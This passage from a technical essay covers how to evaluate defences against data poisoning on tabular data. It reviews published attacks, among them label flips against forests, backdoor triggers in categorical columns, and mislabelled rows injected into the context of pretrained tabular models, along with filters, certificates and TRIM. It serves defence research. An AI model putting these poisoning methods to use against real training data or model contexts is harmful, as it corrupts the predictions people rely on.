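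The same filters did stop earlier attacks. The older gradient attack could not push the Enron error above 10%, even with its rows kept inside the permitted region. The loss filter held the older min-max attack to 10.0% error, but the improved version reached 23.7% with the same data, budget and filters. An ellipse that cuts away the poison is therefore a fair picture of what happens when an attacker ignores the filter.

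Results still varied between datasets. With 3% poisoning, the influence attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% but had no appreciable effect on the digits 1 and 7. The failure of such a strong attack on those digits is informative because the certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues also suggest that poisoning does little damage there.

The attacks in the table assume that the attacker knows how the defender trains. Koh and colleagues also tested attackers who were wrong about this. When the defender used logistic loss instead of hinge loss, or passed over the data only once, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter removed much of the damage. A researcher who sees a loss filter succeed should check that the attack was built for the model the defender trained.

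### Regularisation can help or hurt

Stronger regularisation did not reliably defend against poisoning on Enron, even though it penalises large weights and so limits the effect of any single row. Koh and colleagues varied its strength a hundredfold while the attacker kept planning for the original strength. With the L2 filter, the error generally rose as regularisation became stronger. They explain that a heavily regularised model cannot fit both the clean rows and the poison, so it fits the clean rows worse. The loss filter sometimes worked better, because the changed model gave some poisoned rows a higher loss.

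Cinà and colleagues found the opposite with Beta Poisoning. Support vector machines and logistic regression became less robust as regularisation weakened, both on digits and on small colour photographs. The results may differ because Beta Poisoning places mislabelled rows deep inside the other class, where perhaps only a flexible model would fit them. This explanation is untested, since the experiments also used different data and Cinà and colleagues trained on only 300 or 400 images.

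Neither result justifies a general rule. A comparison should include several levels of regularisation and rebuild the attack for each one. Otherwise the attack may weaken only because the attacker planned for the wrong level. For example, the influence attack fell below 10% error at the weakest setting, while the min-max attack still reached 22%.

### Judging the 2025 defences against Beta Poisoning

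A more recent paper gives a chance to apply these points. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, noticed that Beta Poisoning leaves a pattern. The poisoned rows lie close together, near the centre of a class whose label they do not carry. They built four filters on this:

- The proximity filter removes rows that lie unusually close to their nearest neighbours.
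- The mean-distance filter removes rows that carry one class's label but lie within a set distance of the other class's centre.
- The clustering filter uses the same distances but groups them automatically instead of applying a threshold.
- The neighbourhood filter removes a row if the majority label among its nearest neighbours changes when the neighbourhood doubles in size.

The tests of the filters used the digits 4 and 6 and photographs of aeroplanes and ships, with 20% poison. The proximity and mean-distance filters found every poisoned example and removed no clean ones. The clustering filter was nearly as good. The neighbourhood filter found almost all the poison, but only 55% of the digits and 62% of the photographs it removed were poisoned. Preliminary results on a harder image dataset were slightly worse. None of the tests used tabular data.

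The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the researchers chose each filter's settings to maximise its accuracy, which requires knowing which rows are poisoned. The proximity filter worked best with a threshold between 3 and 5, missing poison at lower thresholds and removing clean rows at higher ones. The researchers report how well the filters detect poison but not how accurate a model trained on the remaining data would be.

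The budget also helps the proximity filter, which by default compares each row with the nearest tenth of the dataset. With 400 clean rows and 20% poison, there are 80 poisoned rows and each row has 48 neighbours, so a poisoned row's neighbours can all be poisoned. At 3% there are only 12 poisoned rows, so at least 30 of each one's 41 neighbours must be clean. The filter might still work, because a row near the centre of a class is fairly close to everything in it, but the gap between poisoned and clean rows would be smaller.

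Most importantly, the attacker did not know about the defence. Gulciftci and Gursoy used the original attack with its default settings and left attacks designed to evade their filters to future work. One obvious candidate is to take genuine rows from outside the training set and insert them labelled as the other class. The proximity filter ignores labels, and these rows are as far from their neighbours as any other genuine row, so the filter cannot tell them apart. This attack would probably do less harm than Beta Poisoning, though not because of the filter.

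Toy data may also make the proximity filter look worse than it is. With two columns, some genuine rows lie near the class centre, where the poison is, so the filter would remove them too, but with hundreds of independent columns practically no genuine row lies there. A team that saw these false alarms on a plot might drop the filter over a problem that disappears on wider data.

### Attacks that weaken when the test changes

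Changes to the model or the training procedure can weaken an attack even without a defence. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) built a benchmark for targeted and backdoor attacks on image classifiers. They reproduced four published attacks under roughly their original conditions, then changed one condition at a time and averaged the results over 100 trials.

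Three poisoning attacks succeeded much less often after changes that were not intended as defences. Feature collision is a targeted attack that alters training images so that the network represents them almost identically to the target image. It succeeded in 92% of trials under the original conditions, but in only 51% when the victim trained with a more common optimiser and with data augmentation. The success rate of convex polytope, a related attack that surrounds the target with poisoned images, fell from 88% to 19%. A hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell from 69% to 18% when the researchers changed the network's architecture. Mirroring the target image cut feature collision's success rate to 7%.

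A researcher who had added a filter and augmentation together could easily have credited the filter with the augmentation's effect. Repeating the no-defence control after every change prevents this mistake.

The benchmark also showed that the percentage of poisoned data does not fully describe a poisoning budget. With 1% of the data poisoned, attack success rates changed with dataset size, without a consistent trend, and the ranking of the feature collision and convex polytope attacks could reverse. Test results should therefore include the number of poisoned rows as well as their percentage.

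Poisoning can work even where older attacks mostly fail. When the victim trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10, feature collision succeeded in about 1% of trials, while a newer attack called Witches' Brew succeeded in 26%. The 2025 study of aeroplane images described earlier reports an average of 79% with a 1% budget, though its setup differs from the benchmark's. A defence that looked safe because the attacks of 2018 had stopped working would have needed testing again with newer attacks.

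The benchmark does not cover indiscriminate attacks, but *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) reports similar inconsistencies for them. Earlier attacks made subtly different assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and the size of the training set, and some were ineffective against neural networks. The paper also warns that small training sets can hide an impractical running time, because many attacks create poisoned rows one after another. An attack that takes a minute on a 100-row toy dataset may be too slow to finish on the full table, and stopping it early makes the defence look better.

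### What a certificate settles

Even if every attack tried fails, a stronger one may succeed. A certificate limits the damage any attack can do, provided its assumptions hold. The minimax bound is such a certificate for linear models, but it depends on where the filter allows points to lie. Partition-based defences such as Deep Partition Aggregation, which takes a majority vote over separately trained models, have certificates that do not depend on where the poisoned points lie.

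If a fixed rule assigns each training row to a group by looking only at that row, an inserted row can change at most one vote. Suppose that 80 of 100 models vote for one class and 20 for the other. Each changed vote narrows the gap of 60 by two, so 29 inserted rows cannot reverse the prediction, wherever the attacker places them and however much he knows. The argument is the same for two columns and for 10,000. (If the attacker can overwrite rows, each change may affect two groups, which halves the protection.)

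This defence is difficult to use because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. To withstand εn inserted rows, the defender needs more than 2εn groups even if the vote is unanimous, so each group contains fewer than about 1/(2ε) clean rows. At ε = 3% the limit is about 17 rows, however long the table is. At ε = 0.1% it is 500, which is far more practical.

Some models can learn from a small group of rows in two dimensions but not in 1,000 dimensions. For example, suppose 10,000 clean rows come from two Gaussian classes with a variance of 1 in every column and centres 3 apart. The rows are divided into 625 groups with eight rows of each class, and each group trains one model, which assigns a test row to the nearer of its two estimated centroids. With two columns, almost every model classifies a typical test row correctly, and the vote withstands about 310 inserted rows, or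 3.1%. With 1,000 columns, of which only one is informative, about 61% of the models classify it correctly. The vote is still correct but withstands only about 70 inserted rows, or 0.7%.

A certified defence's guarantee is equally valid on toy and real data, but it covers much less on real data. A researcher comparing the two should report ordinary accuracy and, for each poisoning budget, the share of test rows that the defence both classifies correctly and certifies. The defence may still hold against more poisoning than it certifies, and only an attack can show that it doesn't.

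### A minimum set of attacks

No fixed list suits every defence, but a test of a filter against indiscriminate poisoning should include at least the attacks below.

| Attack | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Random label flips | A baseline that any serious attack should beat |
| Gradient search inside the filter's permitted region, from several starting points | Whether the filter stops an attacker who optimises the features |
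| The same search with the poison in one clump per class | Whether the filter relies on poison being isolated |
| Poison aimed at a chosen bad model, with low loss under that model | Whether the filter relies on poison being hard to fit |
| An attack written for this defence by someone who has read its code | Whether the defence relies on secrecy |

For budgets well above 3%, the attacker should also recompute the filter as the poison shifts it, since this accounted for most of the influence attack's damage on the digits at a 30% budget. If the defender cares about particular predictions, the set of attacks should also include a targeted one.

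Several signs suggest that an attack is too weak to support a conclusion about the defence. The clearest is that it does little harm with no defence in place, on data where other attacks do a lot. Another is that it does no more harm than random label flips on a wide table. If the filter removes nearly all the poison, the attacker probably ignored the filter. It is also a bad sign if the trained model still misclassifies the poison, because the poison then has high loss and is easy to remove. The loss filter stopped the older min-max attack this way.

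Some signs of a poor search are visible without a second attack for comparison. One is harm that falls when the budget grows, as with the Enron attacks mentioned earlier, or when the permitted region widens. Others are harm that varies widely between starting points and harm that is still rising when the search stops. If an attack misses the peak on the toy data's error map, there is little reason to trust it on data with 1,000 columns.

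A defence deserves credit on the new data if it withstands the full set of attacks and the same attacks clearly harm the undefended model. If the attacks also fail without the defence, the test doesn't show whether the defence works. The researcher then needs a stronger attack, or an upper bound on the damage from poisoning that shows the data are hard to poison.

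## Testing on real tables with trained models

When a table has mixed units, any filter that measures distances depends on how the analyst scales the columns and turns categories such as postcodes into numbers. These choices can change which rows the filter removes, and therefore whether a defence seems to work.

### How units and encodings change what a filter removes

Suppose the customers in one class have an average age of 40 and an average income of €40,000, with standard deviations of 10 years and €10,000. A sphere filter removes the row farthest from this average. There are three candidates:

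- Row A has an age of 90, an income of €42,000 and a postcode that 10% of customers share.
- Row B has an age of 40, an income of €65,000 and the same postcode.
- Row C has an age of 45, an income of €45,000 and a postcode that 0.1% of customers share.

The table shows each row's distance from the average under four ways of preparing the data.

| Row | Years and euros, no postcode | Age and income in standard deviations | Postcode added as 0/1 columns | 0/1 columns also in standard deviations |
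|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,001 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| B | 25,000 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| C | 5,000 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 31.6 |

In the original units, income dominates, so the filter removes B. If income were recorded in thousands of euros, the filter would remove A instead.

The last two columns use one-hot encoding, which gives each postcode its own column. This adds about 1 to every row's squared distance, so it hardly affects which rows the filter removes. But many analysts then divide every column by its standard deviation. For a postcode with a small share f of the customers, that standard deviation is about √f, so living there adds a distance of about 1/√f. After this scaling, the filter removes C, an unremarkable customer from a small village, and keeps the 90-year-old.

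If A is the poisoned row, the same filter succeeds under two of these preparations and fails under the other two. A written claim about the filter should therefore state the encoding, and a test on a table should try at least two encodings.

The attacker can also influence the scaling. Suppose the defender rescales each column to run from 0 to 1, and genuine incomes range from 0 to €100,000. One poisoned row with an income of €10 million puts every genuine income in the bottom hundredth of the scale. Income then barely affects distances, so the attacker's other rows can have any ordinary income without looking unusual. The defender can prevent this by checking that incomes are plausible before rescaling, or by rescaling with the median and interquartile range, which one row cannot change much.

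### Skewed columns, missing values, rare rows and duplicates

Incomes, insurance claims and payments usually include a few very large values. Suppose incomes follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for such data, with a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale. One genuine customer in 1,000 then earns at least 22 times the median, which is more than nine standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian toy dataset would practically never contain a genuine point that far out. A filter loose enough to keep these customers also lets an attacker place poisoned points equally far out, while a stricter filter removes real people. Taking logarithms first puts the same customer 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, which is much closer to the toy data.

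Missing values can move a row towards the centroid or away from it, depending on how the analyst fills them. Filling blanks with the column average moves rows with many blanks towards the centroid. With 100 independent columns measured in standard deviations, a complete row typically lies about 10 from the centroid, but a row with half its values missing lies only about 7 away. Filling the blanks with a code such as −999 makes the same row an extreme outlier. Blanks can also make a filter look better than it is. Attack software usually generates complete rows, so a filter may detect the poisoned rows only because they have no blanks. Copying the pattern of blanks from genuine rows into the poisoned ones removes this difference.

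The main drawback of filtering a table is that it can remove rare but genuine rows, and average accuracy can hide this loss. If 200 of 10,000 customers belong to a small group with unusual records, a filter that drops 5% of the rows could remove all of them. The model would then have no training examples from this group, yet overall accuracy could fall by at most about two points, since predictions for other customers might hardly change. A test should report how many rows the filter removes from each important group and the model's error on that group.

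Exact duplicates are common in tables with few possible values. Five yes-or-no columns allow only 32 different records, so 10,000 rows contain more than 300 copies of each on average. Any row with at least five duplicates has a distance of zero to its fifth-nearest neighbour, so the k-NN filter cannot rank these rows. Deleting duplicates does not help, because it discards the information about how common each record is.

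Near-duplicates can also distort the measurement of harm. Two of the studies below use Musk2, a table of molecules. Its 6,598 rows are different shapes of 141 initial molecules, according to Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022) in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*. Both studies split the rows at random, so shapes of one molecule can appear in both the training and the test data. A model can then score well by matching test rows to molecules in its training data, and a flipped training label may mainly harm predictions for other shapes of the same molecule. Keeping all rows of a molecule, or of a customer, on the same side of the split avoids this.

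### Which rows an attacker can really insert

Most tables have rules that a valid row must obey, such as whole numbers for counts, ranges for single columns and relations between columns. Some of these rules shrink the feasible set much more than others.

A phone company's table might record daytime minutes and night minutes, each from 0 to 100, and total minutes from 0 to 200. Suppose a linear model has a weight of 1 on total minutes, −0.5 on daytime minutes and −1 on night minutes. If an attacker can choose each column freely, the score of the poisoned row can range from −150 to 200, which gives a projected constraint size of 350. In a valid row, the total must equal the sum of the other two columns, so the score is half the daytime minutes and ranges only from 0 to 50. Ignoring this requirement therefore overstates the projected constraint size sevenfold.

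Requiring values to be whole numbers restricts an attacker much less. A count from 0 to 100 can still be set to either extreme, which is usually what an attacker of a linear model wants. The rule makes the search harder but doesn't exclude the most harmful points, so a failed attack on whole-number data is weak evidence that the rule protects against poisoning.

Whether to impose a rule in the test depends on how the data arrive. If the company's own software computes the total, the attacker cannot break the rule, so an attack that breaks it is unrealistic. If the company accepts a partner's spreadsheet without checking it, the attacker can insert impossible rows. Checking the rules is then an easy defence that the researcher should test alongside the filter.

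Label changes pass most of these rules because they leave the features unchanged. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) demonstrated this for regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Its "Flip" attack takes genuine rows, keeps every feature and moves the target value to the opposite end of its valid range. On a table of patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, a poisoning rate of 2% raised the median error of seven models by about 30%.

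An older attack, StatP, sets both features and targets to the extreme ends of their ranges. It harms linear models, but in the same study 10% of such poison raised a neural network's mean squared error only from 0.051 to 0.055, averaged over 26 tables. Genuine rows are rarely extreme in every column at once, so a flexible model, unlike a linear one, can fit the poison without changing its predictions elsewhere. Extreme points on a toy plot may therefore exaggerate the danger to nonlinear models.

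### Why trees respond differently

Most theory in this field concerns linear models, but many people who work with tables use decision trees. A tree sorts rows by a series of questions, such as whether income exceeds €50,000. Each path ends in a leaf, which predicts the majority label of the training rows that reached it.

A decision tree split depends only on the order of the values in a column, so replacing incomes with their logarithms leaves the same rows on each side. If the split is at €50,000, a poisoned row with an income of €10 million lands on the same side as one with €51,000, and the attacker gains nothing by moving it further out. The projected constraint size, which matters a great deal for linear models, has no direct counterpart for trees.

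However, a few labels can matter a great deal. If a leaf holds three customers who repaid a loan and two who defaulted, flipping one label reverses the prediction for everyone who reaches that leaf later. With 30 and 20 customers in the leaf, reversing it would take six flips. The minimum leaf size is therefore worth stating in any claim about trees.

Flipped labels can also change a decision tree's splits. At each step, the training algorithm picks the split with the highest information gain, a measure of how well the split separates the labels. In a small example in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024), flipping one label cuts the gain of the best split from 0.16 to 0.05. Another split may then replace it, which changes the whole tree below that point. This happens more easily deep in a tree, where few rows remain.

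Anisetti and colleagues tested both halves of this argument on random forests. They set selected values to zero, replaced them with values typical of the other class, or moved them outside the valid range, in 10% to 35% of rows and columns. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points on average. Random label flips in the same share of rows lowered it by 9.2 points on average. But the changes to the features were random too, so the first result shows only that forests tolerate crude corruption. They might not withstand an attacker who chose the values carefully.

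A distance filter applied before training a tree model is sensitive to the scale of each column, even though the model is not. A defender can make the filter insensitive to scale too by replacing each value with its rank in the column before measuring distances. Extreme values then look less suspicious, which does little harm when the model would be unaffected by how extreme they are.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives reason for caution about such transformations in its tests of XGBoost, a popular program that builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. On 24 tables, a test labelled "mono_cube" left XGBoost's average accuracy at 86.2%, as one would expect if the test cubes the values, which preserves their order. A test labelled "mono_rank" lowered accuracy to 78.7%. Ranking should hardly affect a tree if training and test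 rows are ranked on a common scale, so they probably were not. A different manipulation, "svd_hide", was the most harmful. It cut accuracy to 75.2%, which the study attributes to a direction that the attack injects into the data.

### Chosen label flips against random forests

Gradient attacks do not work on trees, because changing a value slightly usually has no effect, so Calzavara and colleagues used a greedy search instead. Their attacker knows the training data and settings. He tries flipping each label in turn, retraining the forest each time, then keeps the flip that lowers accuracy most and repeats the process. Attacking a single tree this way, with 5,000 rows and 500 flips, would require training up to 2.5 million trees. Their method, Timber, finds the same flips faster by working out in advance which splits each flip could affect and retraining only the parts of the tree below those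 splits. On Musk2, Timber finished in under two hours, while the plain search had not finished after ten hours.

They attacked forests of 7 to 15 trees on four tabular datasets and allowed the attacker to flip up to 10% of the training labels, all from the positive class. The table shows the F1 score, which is 1 when the model finds every positive row and produces no false positives. The scores under poisoning appear to be for the full 10%.

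| Table | Rows | Columns | Clean | Poisoned | With k-NN relabelling | With bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 6,598 | 166 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 6,497 | 11 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 57 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The k-NN defence gives a row the label of its nearest neighbours if enough of them agree. Bagging trains separate forests on small subsets of the rows and takes a majority vote. Both helped on every table, but on average they left the F1 score 0.16 to 0.17 below its clean value. Calzavara and colleagues chose the settings that gave the defender the best validation score, so a defender with less information might do worse.

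The size of the attacked class fits these results better than the number of columns does. Wine has only 11 columns but lost far more than Spambase, which has 57. If the positive class is the smaller one in each table, flipping 10% of all labels changes about two thirds of that class's labels on Musk2, 40% on Wine and about a quarter on the other two. The drops in F1 follow nearly the same order. Class size also explains why relabelling recovered so little on Musk2, since most neighbours of a musk molecule may carry the wrong label. Four tables are too few to settle this, but a poisoning budget should state the poisoned share of each class as well as of the whole table.

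Musk2 also shows why the measure of harm matters. Accuracy fell only from 96% to 88%, because 85% of the rows are non-musk. The accuracy and F1 score together imply that the poisoned forest found only about a quarter of the musk molecules.

The defences did best on the breast cancer dataset. Calzavara and colleagues point out that this table is simple, since a tree with a single split scores 0.95. Despite its 30 columns, it resembles a well-separated toy dataset, so success there is weak evidence that the defences would work on harder tables.

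Stronger attacks than these may exist. A faster version of Timber, which accepts the first harmful flip it finds, lowered the score on Musk2 to 0.34.

### Voting forests and random flips

Anisetti and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about voting. Like Deep Partition Aggregation, their defence splits the training set into equal parts and trains a model on each, in this case a random forest. They tested it against random label flips. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs, for a single forest and for 21 voting forests.

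| Table | Training rows | One forest: clean | 10% flipped | 35% flipped | 21 forests: clean | 10% flipped | 35% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 1,628 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 69.5 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 81.4 |
| Android malware | 11,607 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 96.2 |
| Spambase | 2,901 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 77.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 90.2 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 864 | 69.9 | 68.1 | 52.3 | 67.6 | 66.2 | 58.3 |

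With 35% of labels flipped, the vote helps on every table and removes the damage completely on Spambase. But Anisetti and colleagues compare each method with its own clean accuracy, which leaves out any accuracy lost by using the defence. With 10% flipped, the 21 forests are less accurate than the single undefended forest on Spambase and diabetic retinopathy. Three forests are a better choice at that level because they beat the single forest on all four tables. Splitting reduces accuracy least on the malware table, probably because each of the 21 forests still has about 550 training rows, compared with only 41 on diabetic retinopathy.

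The kind of flip matters more than the percentage. Randomly flipping 10% of labels lowered a single forest's accuracy on Spambase by 3.2 points, while Timber's chosen flips lowered accuracy by 13 points. The two studies balanced the classes differently and used different forests, so this comparison is rough. Splitting the rows among forests does not reduce the share of poisoned rows in each forest's training data. Voting helps against random flips because they cause different errors in different forests, but an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can cause the same errors in many forests. Anisetti and colleagues' finding that voting adequately protects against label flipping should therefore apply only to random flips.

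### What a wrong guess of ε costs in regression

Jagielski and colleagues proposed TRIM, a defence for regression, in 2018. The defender supplies ε̂, a guess of the budget ε. TRIM first fits a model to a random subset containing 1/(1+ε̂) of the rows. It then measures the model's error on every row and refits the model to the rows with the smallest errors, keeping the subset the same size. It repeats these two steps until the result settles. In their evaluation, they gave TRIM the true ε, which a real defender would not have.

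A wrong guess can make predictions less accurate when the data are skewed. Suppose genuine insurance claims follow an exponential distribution with an average of €1,000, and the model has no features, so it predicts the same amount for everyone. The attacker adds 4% poisoned claims of €10,000 each. The table gives the prediction after TRIM.

| Guess ε̂ | Prediction with no poison | Prediction with 4% poison |
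|---|---|---|
| 0% | €1,000 | €1,346 |
| 2% | €921 | €1,173 |
| 4% | €870 | €1,000 |
| 14% | €706 | €766 |

With the correct guess, TRIM removes all the poison and restores the right answer. With a guess of 2%, it leaves almost half the poison in. With a guess of 14%, it removes genuine large claims, and when there is no poison, this does nearly as much harm as the attack does without a defence. The example is deliberately unfavourable to TRIM. If the errors were symmetric around the prediction, as in most toy data, removing the largest ones would hardly move the average.

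In the regression study, Müller and colleagues try to avoid the need for this guess with iTrim, which runs TRIM with increasing guesses and measures the error on the rows it keeps. Each larger guess lowers this error sharply until the poison is gone, and only slightly after that. iTrim stops at the first guess that lowers the error by less than a set threshold.

The researchers tested both defences against the Flip attack on 26 tables with 2 to 248 columns, using seven kinds of model and poisoning budgets from 0% to 10%. Without a defence, 4% poison doubled the mean squared error of most models. The researchers set TRIM to assume 14% poison and let iTrim search up to 14%, as a cautious defender might. Both defences worked, but iTrim did better, especially when the true budget was far below 14%. On the warfarin table with 2% poison, iTrim reduced the median error from 11.07 to 8.51, compared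 with 8.49 on clean data. The attack reduced the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose (within 20% of the correct dose) by a median of 21%, but with iTrim the median reduction was zero.

These results depend on the error dropping clearly when the poison disappears. In the insurance example without poison, the error keeps falling as TRIM discards genuine large claims. With settings that match the study's (six guesses from 0% to 14%, a threshold of 0.001, and claims rescaled so that €10,000 equals 1), iTrim would stop at 8.4% and predict about €785. The rule as written compares each guess with the previous one, so it can never choose 0%, and with these settings it always discards at least 2.7% of the rows, even from a clean table.

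Huber regression, a simpler method, did almost as well on the warfarin data. It limits the influence of rows with large errors and doesn't require a guess of ε. Without any filtering, its error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46 under attack. Tests of regression defences should include it as a baseline.

The Flip attack is also an easy case for TRIM, because it creates the largest errors the valid range allows. An attacker who knew the defence would choose smaller errors that resemble genuine ones. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports attacks of this kind, which use gradients to optimise both the features and the targets of the poisoned rows. iTrim's success in 2020 should therefore not count as evidence that it works against current attacks until someone repeats the test with them.

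### Backdoors in categorical columns

In a table, a backdoor trigger can be an ordinary-looking combination of values, such as a certain occupation together with a certain region. *CatBack* (2025) describes a backdoor attack based on a new method of converting categorical columns to numbers, and tests the attack against existing defences. It also calls for new measures of how noticeable a change to a table is, since the usual measures for images have no obvious meaning for occupations and regions.

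Filters designed for numerical points struggle to detect triggers that combine common values in a rare way. Suppose 10% of customers are teachers and 10% live in the north, but hardly any northern customers are teachers. The attacker inserts northern teachers with the label he wants. A sphere filter measures distance in each column separately and adds up the results. Both values are common, so these rows don't stand out, whether or not the defender rescales the 0/1 columns. If the trigger were a single rare occupation, a filter on rescaled columns would flag it, but it would also remove every genuine customer with that job.

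A filter that counts combinations of values and compares their labels has a better chance, but it would have to check many combinations. Twenty columns with ten categories each have 19,000 possible pairs of values, and some rare pairs will have mostly one label by chance. A fair test should therefore include triggers that use one, two and three columns, and report how many genuine rare combinations the filter removes.

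### Which toy findings tables have confirmed

The 2021 classification study by Müller and colleagues, which includes a two-column toy dataset called "points", offers the most direct comparison between toy and tabular data. At 5% poison, accuracy fell from 96% to 91% on the breast cancer table and from 88% to 84% on spambase. Their filter brought accuracy back to 95% on breast cancer and restored it fully on spambase. At 10% poison, the filter recovered less than half of the lost accuracy on the two tables. The toy finding that a poisoned model can be used to identify the bad rows in its training data therefore holds on both tables at 5% poison, but only partly at 10%.

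The same study compared filters that use only distance with one that uses the labels of a row's neighbours. The figures below are the approximate shares of the poison that each filter left in the data at a 10% budget.

| Filter | points | Breast cancer | Spambase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance within the class | 11% | 85% | 97% |
| Local density within the class | 13% | 50% | 75% |
| Labels of the ten nearest neighbours | 13% | 11% | 51% |

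The three defences look equally good on the toy data. Only the filter that compares labels still works on the breast cancer table, and none of them works on spambase. Calzavara and colleagues found the same difference between these two tables with another model, another attack and a version of the same neighbour-based defence. This agreement suggests that the difference comes from the tables. The number of columns could contribute, but the breast cancer classes are also unusually easy to separate. Spambase mixes word frequencies with the lengths of runs of capital letters, so differences in scale between columns may matter too. Repeating the comparison with several scalings would be an easy way to test this.

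Several other toy findings remain open. None of these experiments tests a spectral filter on a table with both numeric and categorical columns, although the filter's main advantage is that it can handle many columns. Calzavara and colleagues leave to future work any attack on forests that optimises the features of poisoned rows, and their method does not extend to boosted trees such as XGBoost. No experiment here tests a filter on the same table with and without the table's validity rules, so nobody yet knows how much of an attack's measured strength on tables comes from rows that could never exist.

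## Testing tabular models that learn from rows in their context

### How these models predict without training on the table

A poisoned row can harm a random forest only after the forest trains on it, but it can harm a tabular foundation model without any further training. *TabPFN* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the best-known model of this kind works. Its developers generated about 130 million synthetic datasets, hid some of the labels in each, and trained a neural network to predict the hidden labels from the remaining rows. A user gives the trained network a table of labelled rows, called the context, and a row whose label it should predict. The network processes both in a single pass and returns a probability for each label, without changing its parameters.

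The output approximates p(y | x, D), the probability of label y for a row with features x, given the labelled rows D. It averages over the data-generating processes represented in the synthetic datasets, giving more weight to those that fit D well. D is an input, like x, so anyone who can edit a row of D can change the next prediction. TabICL, another pretrained model, has a different architecture but uses the context in the same way.

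Learning from rows in context changes the timing of an attack. If a bank's model reads its context from a live table of past loan applications, a poisoned row takes effect at the next prediction. Alparslan points out that the attacker can then delete the row, which removes the evidence. If the bank fixes the context once and reuses it, the attacker has to add the row before then, just as they would have to poison a trained model's data before training.

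### One mislabelled copy

With two columns, it seems obvious that a mislabelled copy of a point could flip that point's prediction. This is less obvious with 50 columns, because these models compare rows in an internal representation, where two rows with the same features may not be close.

In a November 2026 preprint, Alparslan tested this on 30 numerical datasets from the public repository OpenML, using the mislabelled copies described earlier. The context held at most 2,400 rows, so a single copy made up as little as 0.04% of it. The table shows the share of previously correct predictions that flipped, averaged over the datasets. The two middle columns split his per-dataset results by number of features.

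| Model | One copy, all tables | One copy, 4 to 10 features | One copy, 11 to 100 features | Three copies, all tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 53% | 39% | 67% | 94% |
| TabPFN | 65% | 48% | 83% | 97% |
| CatBoost | 52% | 41% | 64% | 93% |
| Random forest | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The control, correctly labelled copies, flipped almost no predictions. The intuition from the toy data therefore holds for the pretrained models, although one mislabelled copy is often not enough to flip a prediction.

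It also holds for two of the three models that Alparslan trained on the same poisoned rows. The random forest's result follows from its default settings. Each tree trains on a random sample that has about a 63% chance of including any given row, and it keeps splitting until every leaf contains only one label. The target has the same features as its mislabelled copy, so in any tree that trained on the copy, the target lands in the copy's leaf and receives the wrong label. About 63% of the trees therefore vote for the wrong class, regardless of the number of columns. After one copy was added, the forest still classified a target correctly only when the target had a genuine duplicate with the correct label. A larger minimum leaf size would probably prevent many of these flips, so the result doesn't show that forests in general are this fragile.

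CatBoost's predictions flipped about as often as TabICL's, but on different tables. On a table of candidate pulsars, one copy flipped 59% of CatBoost's predictions and none of the pretrained models' predictions. On phoneme, a table of speech sounds, it flipped 23% of CatBoost's predictions and 98% of the pretrained models'. Across the 30 tables, the rank correlation between CatBoost's results and those of the pretrained models was 0.10 to 0.21, compared with 0.80 between the two pretrained models. Testing one kind of model on a table therefore reveals little about how the other kind would behave on it.

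### Do more columns help the attacker?

The share of flipped predictions tends to rise with the number of features, with a rank correlation of about 0.4 for TabICL and 0.5 for TabPFN. A plausible reason is that a copy is at distance zero from its target in any number of columns, while genuine rows move further away as independent columns are added, so fewer of them are close enough to offset the copy's influence.

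But there are large exceptions. One copy nearly always worked on Phoneme, which has only five features, but on Elevators, which has 18, it flipped only 14% of TabICL's predictions and 26% of TabPFN's. Alparslan did not design the study to measure the effect of width. The wider tables also have fewer rows per column, because he capped the number of rows, and the tables differ in subject and class balance.

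The shape of the boundary between the classes may also matter. On five of the 15 narrower tables, TabPFN's AUC was at least 0.1 higher than that of logistic regression, which suggests that the boundary is curved. (The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive row above a random negative one.) One copy flipped 77% of TabPFN's predictions on these five tables, but 33% on the other ten. A model may have to give individual rows more weight to fit a complicated boundary. But the same split makes little difference on the wider tables, where the figures are 84% and 82%, so this is only a guess.

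In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) gave TabPFN 1,500 synthetic rows with two informative columns and added random columns until there were 512. The AUC stayed high, and the two informative columns continued to receive the most attention, the weight the network gives to each part of its input. The study did not test an attack. Repeating this toy experiment with one mislabelled copy of the target row at each width could isolate the effect of width on poisoning. If the attack's success rate stayed level as columns were added, TabPFN would be ignoring the extra columns when it compares rows. If the rate rose, the extra columns would be isolating the target from its genuine neighbours.

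### Two routes to the same flip

Alparslan also measured what happens inside the two pretrained models, and neither behaves quite as the toy plot suggests.

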